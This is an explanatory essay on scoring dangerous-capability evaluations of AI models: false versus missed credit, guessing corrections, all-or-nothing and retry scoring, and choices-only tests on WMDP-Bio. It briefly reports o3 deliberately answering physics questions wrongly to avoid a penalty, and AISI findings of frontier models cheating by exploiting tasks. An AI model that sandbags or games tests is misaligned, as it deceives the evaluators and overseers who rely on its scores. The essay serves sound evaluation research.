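# Scoring only the final answer in tests for dangerous AI capabilities: does it overstate or understate what models can do?

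## How tests for dangerous capabilities are scored

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm, such as making a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or manipulating people on a large scale. It measures what the model can do rather than what it tends to do when left to itself. Many developers have committed to running such tests, in their safety policies and in promises to governments, and they publish results in the "model reports" or "system cards" that accompany a release. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for such reports, argues that outsiders need the details to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. Developers use the tests to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have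 committed to stronger safeguards or a halt. Ruling in means concluding from the evidence that the model has reached the threshold, and ruling out means concluding that it has not.

Governments and non-profits test models too. In its first two years of testing, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) covered cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and human influence, according to the UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025). Developers let AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so that it can measure what the models can do without them. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center's new name and its mandate to test for cyber,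 biological and chemical risks, but much of the center's published work carries the old name. Among the non-profits, METR concentrates on how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio builds biology tests and briefs officials on the results.

### What earns the point

Most of these tests produce a score that depends on a rule for awarding points. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, illustrates how much the rule matters. Asking someone to name the capital of Laos from memory gives different evidence about their knowledge of geography than asking them to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane.

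The second version is a multiple-choice question, and its score records only which option the model picked. A model can earn the point by knowing the answer, by ruling out the other three options, or by guessing, which works one time in four. Here, a model could beat those odds without seeing the question, because Vientiane is the only option outside Europe. Evaluators can check for such clues by measuring choices-only accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right when it sees the options but not the question. A multiple-response question is stricter, because it contains several statements and gives the point only if the model judges all of them correctly. With four true-or-false statements about Laos, random guessing succeeds one time in sixteen. However, a model that judges three of the four correctly gets the same zero as a model that judges none correctly.

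The first version asks for a short free answer, which the grader compares with a key, so the model can't find the answer by eliminating wrong options. The score still doesn't show whether the answer came from memory, reasoning or a web search, and a rigid key may reject "Viangchan", another spelling of Vientiane. OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice format of ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, with open questions to "make the evaluation harder and more realistic", as McCaslin and colleagues report.

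Long answers need a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade them. Suppose the question is why a sourdough loaf came out flat, and the rubric lists a weak starter, a cold kitchen and too short a rise, any two of which earn full marks. AISI has built tests of this form, with answers of 100 to 400 words. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how a language model sorts each answer into correct, partially correct, incorrect or no answer, after the evaluators have compared its grades with those of human experts. They instruct the grader to treat the rubric as exhaustive. This keeps grades consistent, but a good diagnosis missing from the rubric earns no marks, and an answer that names two listed causes can score well even if it also includes some poor advice. The grading also doesn't test whether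 a reader who followed the answer would bake a better loaf.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* explains that the organisers of a hacking exercise hide a flag, a secret string, inside a simulated environment and count its submission as proof that the model has solved the exercise. On a practice website for an invented bakery, for example, the flag might be in a file that only the administrator can open. The flag is long and random, so a model can't guess it by luck as it could a multiple-choice answer. But the score doesn't show whether the model found the flaw in the website or found a solution that somebody posted online. And a model that got as far as the administrator's page but then looked in the wrong folder scores zero.

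Multi-step tasks have the same form. In τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra, the model plays a customer-service agent who talks to a simulated passenger, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's policy. The usual score is the share of tasks that the model completes successfully on every one of several attempts. It doesn't measure how far a failed attempt got or what a successful one would have been like for the passenger.

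Persuasion tests measure changes in people's opinions. For example, people might rate from 0 to 100 how far they agree that their town should close its high street to cars, talk for ten minutes with a model that argues for closing it, and then rate again. The score is the average shift in their ratings. It doesn't measure whether the model's arguments were true or whether the new opinion lasts until the next morning. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that an agent that gets its way by confusing its counterpart has not shown the same competence as one that deals openly.

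### Answers, steps and mixtures of the two

All the examples so far use answer-only scoring, which gives credit for the final output alone, whatever steps led to it. Process grading judges those steps, which may be reasoning or actions, using checkpoints, a rubric or a review of the transcript. The transcript is the record of the model's messages, tool calls and their results in one run. Some researchers call it a "trace" or "trajectory".

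Xuan and colleagues treat an evaluation as a function E: X → Y, where X is the evidence the evaluator admits and Y is the resulting judgment, such as a grade or a pass. In answer-only scoring, X contains just the final output. In process grading, X must include the transcript, and E must use it. When Xuan and colleagues mapped existing benchmarks for interactive systems, they found many that record the whole run but score only whether it succeeded. Storing transcripts does not make these benchmarks process grading. Using a rubric isn't enough either, because a rubric can be applied to the final answer alone.

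Many tests combine scoring of the final answer with scoring of the process. Some give partial credit for intermediate steps even when the model misses the final goal, such as a point for reaching the bakery's login page and another for getting past it. (The "partially correct" grade in AISI's question sets is instead a middling mark for a final answer.) Others put both kinds of criteria into one rubric. *DeepFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial assignments that can take an analyst 20 to 30 hours or more, has criteria for whether the calculations are right, whether the agent found and used the relevant evidence, and whether that evidence supports its assumptions. *TimeSage-MT* (2026), which tests the analysis of data that change over time, scores the outcome and the analytical process separately. A good outcome with a poor process suggests a shortcut, a leaked answer or luck, while a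 poor outcome with a good process suggests a reasonable approach with a mistake in the execution. Evaluators can also keep the answer-only score and read the transcripts afterwards to check whether it is credible. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, want such checks to become routine.

Two runs from *ClawTrack* (2026), a benchmark that grades agents turn by turn, show what an answer-only score can miss. In one, the agent stumbled on the answer during several turns of irrelevant searching and got a perfect task score, though its process score was 0.38. In the other, the agent worked sensibly at first but never checked its result, delivered something wrong and scored zero. The first looks like false credit, where an agent gets credit without the ability the item is meant to test, and the second looks like missed credit,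 where an agent has the ability but gets no credit. Confirming either would require knowing what the items were meant to test. For example, if the second task was meant to test whether an agent can deliver work that nobody needs to check, zero was the right score.

Process grades also contain errors, especially when a model does the grading. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tested whether these grades add information beyond the outcome and cost of a run. With four judge models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, the added information was indistinguishable from zero. Grades from a 32-billion-parameter judge did add some information on the same transcripts. Process grades therefore need checking as much as final-answer scores do.

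### Too high or too low for what?

A score of 60 per cent can be too high or too low only as an estimate of the target capability, which is the real-world ability the test is meant to represent. People who agree on the score may have different target capabilities in mind.

Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of short questions about cheddar-making correctly. That score greatly overstates its ability to guide a beginner through the whole job. If the job has ten steps and wrong advice at any of them spoils the cheese, the beginner's chance of success is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. The same score understates how much the model can help a professional cheesemaker who is stuck at one step. If she can ask three times and recognise a sound suggestion, her chance of getting at least one right answer is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. Both calculations assume that the model's errors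 are independent, which they probably aren't, because a model that gets something wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. A beginner can also recover from some mistakes. The real figures would therefore be closer together, though still on opposite sides of 60 per cent.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures a harmful outcome behind a gate that actors reach by ladder. Each actor's training, money, equipment and staff already form part of a ladder, and a model adds rungs. The same rungs may take a state laboratory to the gate but leave a novice far below it. This is one reason to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it, and to specify whose uplift was measured. Practice is still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces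 a first draft of guidance, open for comment until February 2027.

Real benchmarks can also both understate and overstate what models can do. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed transcripts from τ-Bench Airline and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. After they removed those tasks, the share that a model solved in all five attempts, averaged over 13 models, rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Some rise was expected, because the search had started from tasks that nearly every model failed, but the researchers also checked each task by hand. The published scores were therefore too low as a measure of ability, though some were too high as a measure of readiness for real customers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same, but pushy simulated passengers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy roughly four times as often.

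Whether a single run deserves credit can depend on the claim being tested. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recounts a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved the customer's problem through a loophole in the policy, but failed to meet the test's constraints. A score of zero is fair if the claim is that the model works within the rules its designers had in mind, but it understates the model's ability if the claim is that it can get a customer what she wants. For dangerous capabilities, whether the model can get the result often matters more, since a shortcut can do as much harm as the intended method. Kirgis and colleagues discuss this objection to process grading under the name "a win is a win". They reply that a test exists to predict what the model will do elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not survive a small change in the environment.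 That seems right, but evaluators still have to decide case by case which shortcuts are quirks and which are skills, based on the claim they want to test.

Batalis suggests two questions from her student journal club: "What did we actually measure? What claims does that support?" She applies them to tests in which a model looks for errors planted in published laboratory protocols. These tests measure how well the model spots planted errors. That is not direct evidence that it can help a person whose experiment has failed, though the two abilities may overlap. CAISI researchers see the same gap between measurement and claim outside biology. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman note that claims about mathematical reasoning often rest on accuracy at answering maths problems.

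Scores can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to whether graders assess answers or steps. One is weak elicitation, which means doing too little to get a model's best performance through tools, prompts, retries or removal of refusals. It can hide an ability from any grader. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of one type of software flaw, and 71 per cent after other researchers gave it better tools. Marking refusals as wrong answers makes an unwilling model look incapable, so AISI's graders give refusals a separate grade. A model may also underperform on purpose. In a run that Kirgis and colleagues quote, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because too good a result would bring a penalty.

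All three push scores down, and Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper one, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability. When only the answer is scored, success proves the ability only if the model solved the task as intended. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warned in July 2026 that a model may appear to show a capability by completing a difficult task when it has actually exploited the task or its environment. The bakery's flag proves that the model could get the string, but somebody has to read the transcript to see how the model got it and whether that took skill at breaking into websites.

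## What measurement theory predicts

False credit raises a test's total score and missed credit lowers it. Which effect is larger depends partly on how capable the model is.

### Where the bias changes sign

Let c be the model's true ability, meaning the share of items on which it has the ability the item is meant to test. Let f be the false-credit rate, the chance that it earns the point on an item where it lacks the ability. Let m be the missed-credit rate, the chance that it earns nothing on an item where it has the ability. The items it can do add c(1 − m) to the score and the items it can't do add (1 − c)f, so the expected score is

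S = c(1 − m) + (1 − c)f

Subtracting c gives the bias:

S − c = (1 − c)f − cm

The term (1 − c)f is the credit a model gets for items it can't solve, and cm is the credit it loses on items it can solve. The two are equal when c = f/(f + m). A model scores too high when c is below this value and too low when c is above it, because a weaker model has more items it can get right by luck and fewer on which it can slip.

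In an invented four-option quiz about cheese-making, a model that doesn't know an answer guesses it correctly a quarter of the time (f = 0.25), and a model that knows it still gets it wrong one time in twenty (m = 0.05). The crossing point is 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83, so the quiz overstates what every model knows except a very good one. Now suppose that in a set of hacking exercises like the bakery website, a model without the skill almost never finds the flag (f = 0.02), but a model with the skill often fails for an incidental reason, such as looking in the wrong folder (m = 0.40). The crossing point is 0.02/0.42, or about 0.05, so the exercises understate the skill of nearly every model.

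| True ability | Score on the quiz | Score on the hacking exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 2% |
| 20% | 39% | 14% |
| 40% | 53% | 25% |
| 60% | 67% | 37% |
| 80% | 81% | 48% |
| 100% | 95% | 60% |

A model with a true ability of 40 per cent in both subjects would score 53 per cent on the cheese quiz and 25 per cent on the website exercises. Someone comparing the raw scores might conclude that the model knew more about cheese than about websites.

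Calculating the expected score doesn't require the items to be independent, because averages add up whether or not errors cluster. Clustering only makes the score vary more around its expected value. Calculating the crossing point assumes that f and m stay the same as ability changes, which is doubtful. For example, a stronger model may also be better at spotting clues in the options, in which case f rises along with c.

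Education researchers call the two error rates "guess" and "slip". *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) defines a guess as a right answer from a student who hasn't mastered all the required skills, whether by "guessing or other factors". *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026) reports separate guess and slip rates for every question on a physics test built on the same statistical model. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies that model to AI benchmarks. Since the rates can differ from question to question, a crossing point may move when evaluators change the mix of questions.

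Graders make errors of both kinds too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same formula for a language model that marks answers right or wrong. In their example, the grader accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, so the raw score is too high when true accuracy is below 0.75 and too low when it is above. These errors combine with the test's own. Suppose that this grader marked a set of open tasks with the same f and m as the hacking exercises, and that its mistakes did not depend on whether the model had the ability. The false-credit rate would rise from 0.02 to 0.31 (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3), the missed-credit rate would fall from 0.40 to 0.34, and the crossing point would move from 0.05 to 0.48. Models with true rates between those two points would then score too high instead of too low.

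### Correcting for guessing

Examiners have been trying to remove false credit for about a century. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, found 21 ways of scoring a question with one right option, and they trace the idea of subtracting wrong answers from right ones to 1920. The classical correction for guessing follows from the formula for S. Assume that nobody who knows an answer ever slips, so that m = 0, and write g for the chance of guessing right. Then S = c + (1 − c)g, and solving for c gives

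c = (S − g)/(1 − g)

Exam boards usually write this as the number right minus W/(C − 1), where W is the number wrong and C is the number of options. Someone who guesses at random among four options gets about one right for every three wrong, so the formula subtracts one point for every three wrong answers (Frary, 1988, *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*). The two versions agree when the candidate answers every question.

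With four options, the guessing rate g is 0.25, and a score of 0.70 becomes 0.45/0.75 = 0.60 after correction. But if the model scores 52 per cent when it sees only the answer choices, evaluators might set g at 0.52 instead. The same 0.70 then becomes 0.18/0.48 = 0.375, which lowers the estimate of what the model knows by more than a third even though its answers haven't changed.

Treating either figure as the truth would be a mistake, because both depend on the assumption that a candidate either knows the answer or guesses it at a fixed rate.

 

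Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that candidates guess blindly when they don't know the answer "usually totally implausible". Candidates can rule out some options. Frary imagines a student who doesn't know the answer to any of 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the other three gives 5 right and 10 wrong on average, for a corrected score of 1⅔ instead of zero. That score is false credit if the target capability is producing the answer unaided. If the target is choosing sensibly between suggestions, the student's partial knowledge is part of the ability, and a score of zero would be missed credit.

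Badly written options can raise g much further. WGU Labs, which is building a system that generates exam questions, gave 12 technology students three-option items about nursing or primary teaching, and removed the question from half of the items. Most of the students said they knew little about the subject, but the group averaged 67.1 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent expected by chance. They did about as well without the question as with it. The right option was often longer or sounded more professional than the others.

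Setting g at the choices-only accuracy corrects for such clues, but it can correct too much. The correction is accurate only if the clues help as often on questions the model doesn't know as on those it does. A model that knows a lot about cheese may notice that only one of four statements about rennet is true, or work out the question from the choices. Some of its choices-only accuracy then comes from the knowledge that the evaluators want to measure.

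False beliefs cause the opposite problem. A model that firmly believes a wrong option never picks the right one by luck. If it knew no answers, held false beliefs on half the questions and guessed blindly on the other half, it would score 0.125, and the correction would put its ability at −0.17. Kanzow and colleagues add that people also get questions wrong despite knowing the answer, for example by copying it into the wrong box. Allowing for those slips gives a fuller correction:

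c = (S − f)/(1 − f − m)

Lee and colleagues use this formula, which goes back to Rogan and Gladen (1978), and estimate both error rates from human-labelled answers. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 labelled answers to get a confidence interval narrower than 0.1. Although people can label whether an answer is right, they can't directly label whether the model had the ability behind it, which is what the test was supposed to find out. Reading transcripts helps but still requires judgement.

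Correcting a score for guessing doesn't by itself improve a decision based on it. In *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) simulated exams with five options per question and a pass mark set at 50 per cent knowledge. That pass mark equals a raw score of 60 per cent, or a corrected score of 50 per cent, and exactly the same candidates passed either way. The correction matters when somebody compares the score with a cut-off that hasn't been adjusted for it, or with a score from a test with a different guessing rate, g.

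Luck still affected results in the simulation after the bias was removed. A candidate with 45 per cent knowledge, who should fail, passed 24 per cent of the time on a 100-question exam and 9 per cent of the time on a 300-question one. These figures assume independent answers. Questions that draw on the same few facts would give less information than the same number of independent questions.

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, suggest penalising wrong answers and letting the model abstain, which would reward models for abstaining on questions they would otherwise get wrong. If the model answers every question, the penalty only rescales the score, as in Pink and colleagues' exams.

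Even a perfect correction for lucky guesses would not remove the difference between recognising an answer and producing one. Frary compares a dictated spelling test with a multiple-choice version. The multiple-choice scores will tend to be higher, partly because people can recognise spellings that they couldn't write. He sees no way to predict the size of the gap from theory, so measuring it requires giving both tests.

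### When everything must be right

Guessing rarely succeeds on multiple-response questions because they are scored all-or-nothing. With n true-or-false statements, blind guessing gets them all right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1 in 64 for six statements. But someone who judges each statement correctly with probability 0.9 gets all six right with probability only 0.9⁶, or 0.53. The 0.9 includes lucky guesses. Someone who knew 90 per cent of the statements and tossed a coin for the rest would judge 95 per cent correctly and get all six right with probability 0.74.

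Several published biology tests work this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, applies the rule to questions with four to ten statements and gives no partial credit. Beam, Reflection's first open model, scored 48.5 per cent on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a set of 200 questions about routine laboratory knowledge. If its errors were independent and all statements were equally hard, Beam would need to judge about 83 per cent of statements correctly to get that score on four-statement questions, or about 93 per cent on ten-statement questions.

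Errors on different parts of a question are rarely fully independent. Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum*, rescored 828 answers that dental students had given to questions with five or six true-or-false statements. The students averaged 0.861 when each statement was scored separately and 0.512 when only fully correct answers counted. Independent errors would have lowered the second average to 0.47 for five statements and 0.41 for six, so the errors clustered, as they would if some questions were harder or some students weaker than others. Even with this clustering, all-or-nothing scoring lowered the average by about 35 percentage points.

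The same arithmetic applies to tasks with several steps. A model that succeeds at each of ten steps 90 per cent of the time will complete the whole task 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), if failures are independent and it can't go back and repair them. Without independence, the completion rate could be anywhere from 0 per cent, if every run failed at exactly one step, to 90 per cent, if all the failures fell in the same runs. If failures were independent and the model noticed each one and got one fresh attempt at that step, it would succeed at 99 per cent of steps and complete the task 90 per cent of the time.

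As with the cheddar questions, whether 35 per cent is too low depends on the target capability. The figure is right if the capability is finishing the job alone, but much too low if it is helping a competent person who can fix one mistake.

Scores on long tasks also rise unevenly as models improve. Under the same assumptions, a model that succeeds at 70 per cent of steps finishes 3 per cent of ten-step tasks, compared with 35 per cent for a model that succeeds at 90 per cent of steps and 90 per cent for one that succeeds at 99 per cent. The 70 per cent model has a 56 per cent chance of finishing none of twenty such tasks. Failing every task is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, since the model could be getting most steps right and need only a modest improvement to start finishing tasks.

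### What retries change

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 10 per cent, that chance is 65 per cent in ten attempts and 88 per cent in twenty.

How much repeated attempts help an attacker depends on whether the attacker can check the results. Someone breaking into a website knows at once whether a login works, so nineteen failures may take only an afternoon. Someone following a laboratory protocol may not learn for weeks that it has failed. If each protocol from the model independently has a 10 per cent chance of working, ten would include at least one good one 65 per cent of the time, but a person who can't tell which it is and has time to try only one still has a 10 per cent chance. The relevant k is the number of answers the person can test, which may be much smaller than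 the number the model can produce. A single-attempt score therefore understates the threat more for break-ins than for slow laboratory work, although a well-funded group could run several protocols at the same time.

The formula overestimates success when success depends more on the task than on luck. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine also has an average success rate of 10 per cent, but retries do not raise it. In general, if p varies between tasks, putting the average p into the formula gives an upper limit on the average success rate with retries.

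Reflection reports both kinds of score for a computational biology task with ten design targets. Beam passed 23 of 28 attempts, or 82.1 per cent, and solved each target at least once in three attempts. The formula predicts a three-attempt score of 99.4 per cent, which is consistent with this result, but ten targets are too few to test it properly. Reflection left out two attempts that ran out of time, and counting them as failures would lower the single-attempt rate to 76.7 per cent. A program checked every design, so the three-attempt score applies to a user with an equally good checker. Reflection also cautions that passing these checks doesn't show that a design would work in a laboratory.

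Allowing retries also raises the crossing point, because a model becomes more likely to succeed by luck and less likely to fail through a slip. In the invented hacking exercises, giving credit for any success in five independent attempts raises f from 0.02 to about 0.10 and lowers m from 0.40 to 0.01. The crossing point rises from 0.05 to 0.90, so the exercises go from understating nearly every model's ability to overstating that of most models. Requiring success in all five attempts, as the strict score for τ-Bench Airline does, lowers the crossing point instead. A model with the skill for every exercise would then score 8 per cent.

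### Comparing a model with human experts

Evaluators often avoid interpreting a raw score by giving the same test to human experts. If f and m are the same for the model and the experts, the difference between their scores is

S(model) − S(experts) = (1 − f − m) × (c(model) − c(experts))

Comparing two scores cancels the part of the bias that shifts both equally, and if f + m is less than 1, whoever is truly better scores higher on average. The size of the gap is still wrong, because the true gap is multiplied by 1 − f − m. On the cheese quiz, where that factor is 0.70, a true lead of 20 points shows up as 14.

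These rates can differ between experts and models. Suppose the experts know 60 per cent of the answers and score 67 per cent, with f = 0.25 and m = 0.05. A model has the knowledge to answer only 50 per cent of the questions and has the same m, but it uses clues in the options well enough to have an f of 0.52. It scores 73.5 per cent and appears to outperform the experts, although they know more of the answers.

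Differences in m can instead hide a model's real lead over experts. Reflection doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers on its all-or-nothing tests, so a model that declines to answer loses points for a reason that seldom applies to a paid expert. Formatting can also lower a model's score. Some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and Reflection removed it so that the scoring program wouldn't treat clear answers as missing. Suppose such problems gave a model an m of 0.25, against 0.05 for the experts, on a test with f = 0.02. A model with a true ability of 70 per cent would score 53 per cent, while experts with a true ability of 60 per cent would score 58 per cent.

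*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data, from a comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions graded by a language model. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by 1 − f − m, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. One grader scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on just one of them can put the wrong model ahead with apparently high confidence. The smaller 1 − f − m is, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch between the models' error rates.

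All-or-nothing scoring also widens the gap between models and experts. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, Beam scored 48.5 per cent, against a reference score of 33 per cent, which SecureBio reports as above the median expert's score. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, those scores would correspond to judging about 89 and 83 per cent of statements correctly, so a lead of 15.5 points on the test would be a lead of about 6 points per statement. Carelessness could account for part of that lead. Under the same assumptions, an expert who knew everything but misread one statement in twenty would score only 74 per cent, because a single error loses the whole question.

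The experts also answered only questions matched to their own fields, while Beam answered all 200. This probably helps the experts, who would likely do worse outside their specialities, but it means the two scores come from different sets of questions. Assuming the same values of f and m for both would cancel the bias only if the experts' questions were, on average, as easy to guess and as easy to slip on as the full set.

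## Experiments that change the answer format

Researchers can't work out the false-credit and missed-credit rates in these formulas from a raw score alone. They can learn something about them by keeping a test's questions the same and changing what the model sees or how it has to reply.

### WMDP-Bio without the questions

WMDP-Bio is a public set of 1,273 four-option questions that cover biology related to weapons but are harmless in themselves. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used it to test whether filtering the relevant texts out of a model's training data keeps the model from learning this biology. The test only works if a model needs that knowledge to score well, and there were reasons to doubt this. For instance, always picking the longest option scores 46 per cent.

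Given WMDP's answer options without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B picked the right option 54.67 per cent of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38 per cent and OLMo 2 32B 50.12 per cent, against 25 per cent by chance. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly end in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so that model at least is unlikely to have memorised the answers. All three models got the same 405 questions right, or 31.81 per cent of the set. If their successes had been independent, they would have coincided on only about 180 questions, so the models must have been responding to some of the same features of the options.

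O'Brien and colleagues then made two harder versions of the test. One leaves out the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. By subtraction, the three models' choices-only accuracy on those 868 is between 27 and 34 per cent. That is close to chance, but partly because the researchers had removed questions the models had answered correctly.

The other version, which researchers call a cloze test, shows the model only the question, without the answer options. It leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those where the answer is "all of the above", and keeps 1,076. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjusts for their length, and treats the most probable one as the model's choice. The model can't compare the options, but the program still chooses among four answers, so random guessing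 would still score 25 per cent.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 solved from the options | The other 868 | Options not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 79.51% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60% | 87.16% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 89.14% | 64.63% | 46.28% |

O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model themselves, without removing anything from its training data. All of these are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is informative. Every model scored lower on the 868 questions than on the full set, and lower still on the cloze version, which doesn't list the options. The order of the models also changed. Gemma-3 led the unfiltered model by 8 points on the full set but tied with it on the cloze version, where Tulu-3 overtook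 Llama 3.1.

Not all of the fall from 52.79 to 36.34 per cent should be read as false credit. Questions that three other models can answer from the options alone are probably easier than average, so leaving them out makes the test harder for reasons other than the loss of clues. Cloze scoring may also miss real ability. Chandak, Goel and colleagues tried it on maths problems in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) and found that the results had almost nothing to do with whether the model could solve them. One likely reason is that the model cannot reason before it answers.

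### What the discarded questions measure

The filtering experiment weakens the case for leaving out the 405 questions, because it gives some reason to doubt that the models got them right without knowing any biology. If the models had relied only on clues in the wording, a model trained without the relevant biology should have done about as well on those questions as one trained with it. The more heavily filtered model scored 49.14 per cent on them, down from 73.33 without filtering. On the other 868 questions, filtering lowered the score by fewer points, from 43.20 to 34.68 per cent. After the correction for guessing, filtering removed about half of the score in both groups.

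Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't seem to explain the difference. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a more lightly filtered model and the unfiltered model extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, each model's score on the 868 questions rose by only two points. Success on the discarded questions therefore seems to have depended a good deal on knowledge of biology. But the heavily filtered model still scored almost twice as high as expected by chance, so shallow clues could explain many of the correct answers.

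Reading biology may also teach a model what a right answer sounds like. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained filtered models on biology texts that they had deliberately filled with errors, and the models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models better at exploiting the answer options. If so, the filter also removed some ability to recognize right answers without knowing the biology.

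Further evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models 1,000 questions from each of three general benchmarks, both in full and with only the answer options. All the models beat chance from the options alone. GPT-5, for example, got 55.7 per cent on primary-school science. The researchers then read 180 options-only answers from three of the models to see how those models had reasoned.

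Some of the reasoning was shallow, as critics of multiple choice would expect. One model picked 1.5 from a list of numbers because it looked the "messiest". More often, though, the models recalled facts, rejected options that were false whatever the question, or inferred the missing question. On the science set, when a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the real one 83 per cent of the time if it then picked the right option, and 9 per cent of the time if it picked a wrong one.

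The written reasoning may not have produced the answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence, even though it passed three standard checks. They also can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, although none of the guesses reproduced a question word for word. A virology question about a specialised laboratory method may also be much harder to reconstruct from its options than a primary-school science question, in which case clues would account for more of the choices-only success on WMDP-Bio.

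Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, suggest a narrower definition of a shortcut. Their tool flags a question only if a panel of three models, shown just the options, picks the right one but guesses wrongly what the question was. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that picks the can because it's the only drink has used a shortcut, but one that infers the question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to recycle, has more or less answered it. The best judge model the researchers tested agreed with human labels on 82 per cent of questions.

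Applying this rule to WMDP-Bio would presumably restore some of the 405 questions. O'Brien and colleagues counted only whether the three models picked the right option, so we can't tell from their results how many. The true effect of clues on the unfiltered model's score is probably smaller than the gap between 52.79 and 43.20 per cent suggests.

Flawed options can also lower a score. The *BenchMarker* paper reports that models do better on questions available online and worse on questions with several writing errors. Attempts to repair a benchmark can add new errors. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular general-knowledge test, has up to ten options per question instead of four, and a language model wrote many of the extra ones. Scores fell, but some of the new options were implausible and others were also correct, so a model could choose a correct answer and get no credit.

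The extra options didn't remove the clues either. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41 per cent on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10 per cent, and 39 per cent on the original four-option test, where chance is 25 per cent. These scores measure how well the options alone can predict the answer, not how much an ordinary model relies on those clues. Without the training, the same model scored 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

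### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Even a model that sees the question can choose the right option through faulty reasoning. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that reached the right option by rejecting the wrong ones for mistaken reasons. The model gets full marks if only its final answer is scored, but a person who had asked it for advice would also have received the mistaken reasons.

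Liu and colleagues tested how much answer options help by turning open-ended questions into multiple-choice ones, each with the correct answer and five plausible wrong ones. A model that can answer 40 per cent of the questions without options should score 50 per cent with them if it guesses at random on the rest. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained more than random guessing can explain, so they were also using the options in other ways, such as eliminating wrong ones or recognising an answer they couldn't recall.

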